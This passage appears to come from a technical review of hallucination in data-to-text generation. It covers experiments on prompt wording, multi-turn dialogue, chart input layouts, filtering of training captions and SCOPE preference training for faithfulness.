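Kochelka and colleagues ran a controlled test of wording. Nine open models, from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3.5 122B, turned 2,847 sets of one to nine facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some sets were true, some had altered facts, and some described invented people and places.

The basic prompt told the models to use only the given facts, leave none out and keep every number. For a second run, the researchers added a paragraph warning that some facts might contradict what the models had learned and telling them to treat every fact as authoritative, without correcting or hedging.

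The average score barely changed, from 4.46 to 4.45. About 89% of the texts kept the same score, and nearly half were identical word for word. But Gemma 4 E2B gained 0.12 points, and Llama 4 Scout lost 0.19. The largest changes for single texts came from formatting in Upper Sorbian, one of the four languages tested, which has about 25,000 speakers.

Instructions may still help. The extra paragraph repeated rules already in the basic prompt, and several models had little room to improve because they scored above 4.8 without it. Nobody ran the models without the basic rules.

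Models occasionally overrode the data. One set of facts dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. The gap of 0.05 points between true and altered facts suggests that such cases were rare.

The language of the prompt and output had a much larger effect. The average score was 4.87 in English and 3.46 in Upper Sorbian, and the smallest models fell from 4.70 to 1.43. The judge automatically gave a 1 to any text in the wrong language or in the format of the raw data, and the small models often failed to write Upper Sorbian at all, so most of this drop isn't due to hallucination. Kimi reported unsupported information in 3.1% of English texts and 1.5% of Upper Sorbian ones. The Upper Sorbian figure may be too low, because the judge's instructions called for a single error entry when a text failed the language check, so other errors in that text could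 go unrecorded.

Most models also scored lower when they had more facts to express. Qwen3 1.7B's score fell from 3.69 with one fact to 3.25 with four or more, while gpt-oss-120b's stayed at about 4.95. The larger sets contained different facts, so the number of facts may not be the only cause.

### The same data inside a conversation

Many people give a model data in the middle of a chat. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) tested whether this affects the model's reasoning, using questions about trains, hotels, restaurants and sights. In the isolated version, the model receives one message with the data and a question, such as how often trains run in the evening. In the dialogue version, the model plays a travel assistant. The same data appear as the result of an earlier search, and the user asks the same question after several turns.

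The test covered eight models and eight kinds of question, with 100 examples of each kind. The scores measure correct answers, so they can't be converted into hallucination rates. But the task resembles data-to-text generation, because the models had to read structured records and write something true about them.

Because the models replied in ordinary sentences, another language model extracted the answer from each reply, and a program compared it with the correct one. The researchers checked 5,760 of these extractions by hand and used the results to correct the scores:

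corrected score = score from all extracted answers − average scoring error in the checked sample

If the extraction inflated a model's score by 2 points in the checked sample, the correction subtracts 2 points from its overall score.

Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 on the isolated questions, where 1 is perfect. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, at just over 0.70, because it often tried to write Python code instead of answering. Scores were substantially lower in the dialogue, especially for small models, and the drop was statistically significant even for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kartáč and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time:

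| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Spread the isolated question over several turns | Lower |
| Merge the dialogue into one request | Higher |
| Add the travel-assistant role to the isolated question | Lower for about half of the models |
| Remove the tools from the dialogue | Often higher, but still below the isolated version |
| Remove topics the question doesn't need | Mixed |
| Tell the assistant to take more time if it needs to reason | Higher for some models, but a large gap remained |

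The evidence is strongest for the number of turns, because adding turns to the isolated question made the answers worse and removing turns from the dialogue made them better.

The models also wrote much shorter replies in the dialogue, even without an instruction to be brief. They often gave an answer before the working, so the working could not influence it. Command A quoted £1,024 for a hotel booking and then listed costs of £750, £365 and £73, which add up to £1,188. Qwen3 30B wrote that trains ran every 30 minutes when they ran every hour, and invented every second departure in its list to match.

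Other misreadings of the records had no such explanation. Claude wrote that a restaurant was closed on Thursdays when the data showed it was open. DeepSeek V3.2 calculated a 60% discount by charging 60% of the price. The researchers found these examples by reading cases that a model had answered correctly in isolation but incorrectly in the dialogue. They didn't report how common each kind of mistake was.

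A company that tests a prompt on single requests and then builds it into a chatbot should measure the error rate again in the chatbot.

### Reasoning, tools and revision

A model that reasons before it replies should be less likely to commit to an answer too early. Kartáč and colleagues mention this option but consider it too slow and expensive for live conversation, and they didn't test it.

Evidence from descriptions of data on whether reasoning reduces errors is indirect. In the FreshTab study, DeepSeek's 70B reasoning model, a further-trained version of Llama 3.3, made somewhat fewer errors than Llama 3.3 itself. But the extra training may have changed more than whether the model reasons, and some of the DeepSeek model's outputs were empty. In ChartHal, giving GPT-5 more time to reason hardly helped.

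Tools can help or hurt depending on what they do. The travel assistant's tools could search for trains and make bookings but couldn't calculate a price or a distance, so for these questions their descriptions only made the prompt longer. ChartInsighter's tools analysed the data, and the system hallucinated much less than GPT-4 alone, although some of the improvement may have come from revising its drafts.

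How well revision works depends on the quality of the feedback. The revision prompt in *XQDT* (2026) gives a model its previous text and a checker's comments, and tells it to compare the comments with the data and leave correct passages alone. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) shows why the comments need checking. In that study, one model wrote explanations of an AI system's predictions and others criticised them, but some explanations were still unfaithful after three rounds. Sometimes the feedback named an error without explaining how to fix it, and sometimes it reported an error that didn't exist.

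### Keeping labels next to values

The older experiments by ul Islam and colleagues tested their explanation for the wrong percentage in the road-rage output. They changed the layout of the chart data during both training and use. In shortened form, the two layouts look like this:

| Layout | Input for the road-rage chart |
|---|---|
| 2022 system | Title, 53, 26, 17, 13, 4, received a gesture, shouted or swore, made a gesture, felt in danger, left the car |
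| New | Title, situation and share of respondents, received a gesture 53, shouted or swore 26, made a gesture 17, felt in danger 13, left the car 4 |

Researchers trained T5, a small language model by today's standards, with a new input layout on Obeid and Hoque's collection of about 8,000 charts. None of the 50 outputs they checked contradicted the chart, compared with 22 of 50 from Obeid and Hoque's own system.

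This improvement can't be credited to the layout alone, because Obeid and Hoque used a different network and their input had no chart titles. A fairer comparison trains T5 with each format on the same charts. The researchers scored this comparison with NUBIA, an automatic metric that estimates, among other things, how strongly an output contradicts the reference text. A lower contradiction score is better.

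| Collection | Input format | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|
| Obeid and Hoque | Original | 67.8 |
| Obeid and Hoque | Original plus title | 23.5 |
| Obeid and Hoque | New | 22.3 |
| Kantharaj and colleagues | Original | 22.9 |
| Kantharaj and colleagues | Original plus axis labels | 23.9 |
| Kantharaj and colleagues | New | 21.3 |

Adding the title made by far the biggest difference. Obeid and Hoque's format already kept values close to their labels, so only the last two rows show the effect of moving values and labels together. The contradiction score fell by 2.6 points, and NUBIA's score for logical agreement rose from 33.0 to 39.3. This supports the researchers' explanation, but the effect is modest.

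The new layout didn't prevent every mix-up. A T5 model trained with it on the larger collection correctly wrote that 13% of respondents had felt threatened, but combined this with the label for getting out to confront another driver. It also dated the survey to April 2015, although the chart gives only the year.

The layout also did not prevent unsupported statements. They appeared in 18 of the 50 outputs from the model that produced no contradictions, compared with 13 of 50 from Obeid and Hoque's system.

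### Unsupported sentences in the training texts

Ul Islam and colleagues blamed the training texts for these statements, since 20 of the 50 reference texts they checked contained information that wasn't in the chart. The road-rage outputs fit this explanation. Three separately trained models all added the claim about driving licences, presumably because captions for similar surveys included it.

To test the idea, they used AutoChart, a collection whose texts they considered free of hallucinations. They made a second version by having GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continue a random sentence from each text and inserting the continuation at a random place. They trained one T5 model on each version and checked 50 outputs from each. The model trained on the clean texts made no unsupported statements, while the one trained on the altered texts made them in 27 of its 50 outputs.

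Only the training texts differed, so this comparison is the study's best evidence that models learn to add unsupported information from their training data. The size of the effect may not carry over to real captions. GPT-2's additions were cruder than the background information a human writer would add, and 43 of the 50 outputs from the model trained on these additions were also repetitive.

### Filtering the training texts

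The researchers then tried to clean the real captions automatically. An entailment model scored each sentence separately against the chart data, and a program deleted every sentence that scored below 0.3 out of 1. The exact threshold mattered little, since supported sentences in a sample averaged 0.89 and unsupported ones 0.09.

The researchers trained T5 separately on the original and the filtered captions, using the new layout for both. They checked 50 outputs from each model themselves and also recruited 25 people from the UK to rate them, with five people rating each output.

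| Measure | Original captions | Filtered captions |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with unsupported statements (researchers) | 18 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Ratings that reported outside information | 38% | 17% |
| Ratings that accepted the values as correct | 56% | 76% |
| Average informativeness, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The researchers and the raters both found less outside information after filtering, but they disagreed about whether the values were correct. The researchers found no contradictions in the first model's outputs, while the raters accepted the values in only 56% of cases. The form asked raters to select the summaries with correct values, so a summary that a rater forgot to select might have counted as wrong.

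The filter left unsupported information in 31 of 100 sampled captions. If that sample is representative, the share of faulty captions fell only from 40% to 31%, which seems too little to explain the drop from 18 faulty outputs to 4. The filter may have removed most of the unsupported sentences but left one in many captions.

Some of the improvement may also come from shorter outputs. After filtering, 28% of the model's summaries had only one sentence, and background such as the licence claim tends to come at the end. The small drop in informativeness wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers didn't measure how much the summaries covered.

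Word-overlap metrics barely reflected the improvement. BLEU rose from 33.9 to 34.2, and ROUGE-2 fell from 44.8 to 43.7, so a developer who relied on ROUGE-2 might have rejected the filter.

### Training on deliberately faulty texts

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, took a different approach. They kept the reference texts and created unfaithful texts for the model to learn to avoid. The method has three steps:

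1. Train a language model in the ordinary way on half of the data.
2. For each source in the other half, generate a faulty text one token at a time. Usually the trained model, which sees the source, chooses the next token. With probability α, the original untrained model chooses it instead, without seeing the source.
3. Train the model from step 1 to prefer the reference text to the faulty one.

In step 2, the original model continues the sentence with whatever sounds plausible. For example, after "The survey took place" in a text about road rage, the model might add "online".

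Step 3 minimises this quantity, called the loss, where y is the reference text and y⁻ the faulty one:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y) / p₀(y)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a text for that source, and p₀ is the probability it gave after step 1. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start, p equals p₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the first logarithm to 2 and lowers the second to −3, the loss falls to −log σ(0.5) = 0.47.

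Values of α from 0.4 to 0.6 worked best. If α is too low, the faulty text is so similar to good text that training makes both less likely, and the model starts repeating itself. If α is too high, the faulty text is easy to recognise and the model learns little.

The table compares ordinary training with SCOPE for Llama 2 7B. The score is Dušek and Kasner's entailment metric, out of 100, and the last column gives GPT-4's judgments of which text was more faithful. FeTaQA consists of questions about Wikipedia tables.

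| Data | Ordinary training | SCOPE | GPT-4 preferred SCOPE / tie / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | 46.4 | 51.9 | 35% / 47% / 18% |
| E2E | 92.6 | 94.6 | 11% / 85% / 4% |
| FeTaQA | 39.1 | 43.0 | 30% / 46% / 25% |
| WebNLG | 79.4 | 83.4 | 30% / 56% / 14% |

Four other methods for improving faithfulness barely changed the ToTTo score, which stayed between 46.2 and 46.7. With the larger Llama 2 13B, however, SCOPE lowered the E2E score from 93.4 to 91.6.

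Duong and colleagues chose α by maximising the same entailment metric on separate validation data, which gives SCOPE an advantage on that metric and makes human judgments important. Five people compared 125 pairs of ToTTo descriptions and judged SCOPE's more faithful in 50 pairs, the other model's in 19, and neither in 56. This is a clear preference, but it doesn't show how many errors either model made. SCOPE's texts also repeated more of the table's content, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from leaving facts out.

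Because SCOPE always treats the reference text as the better one, it could teach a model to repeat any unsupported statements in the reference texts. ToTTo's annotators had already removed such statements, but a company's old product descriptions might contain many.

Another option is to use fewer human-written texts. Wang and colleagues started with only 100 pairs of data and text and used cycle training, in which one model turns data into text and another turns the text back into data. The second model is less able to recover the data if the text has dropped or changed a fact, so training the two together favours faithful texts. On four datasets, this did nearly as well as training on all the available pairs, judged mostly by automatic metrics. Distillation from a larger model can also reduce errors. In Song and colleagues' tests with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, it cut the share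 of hockey reports with an error from 94% to 32%.
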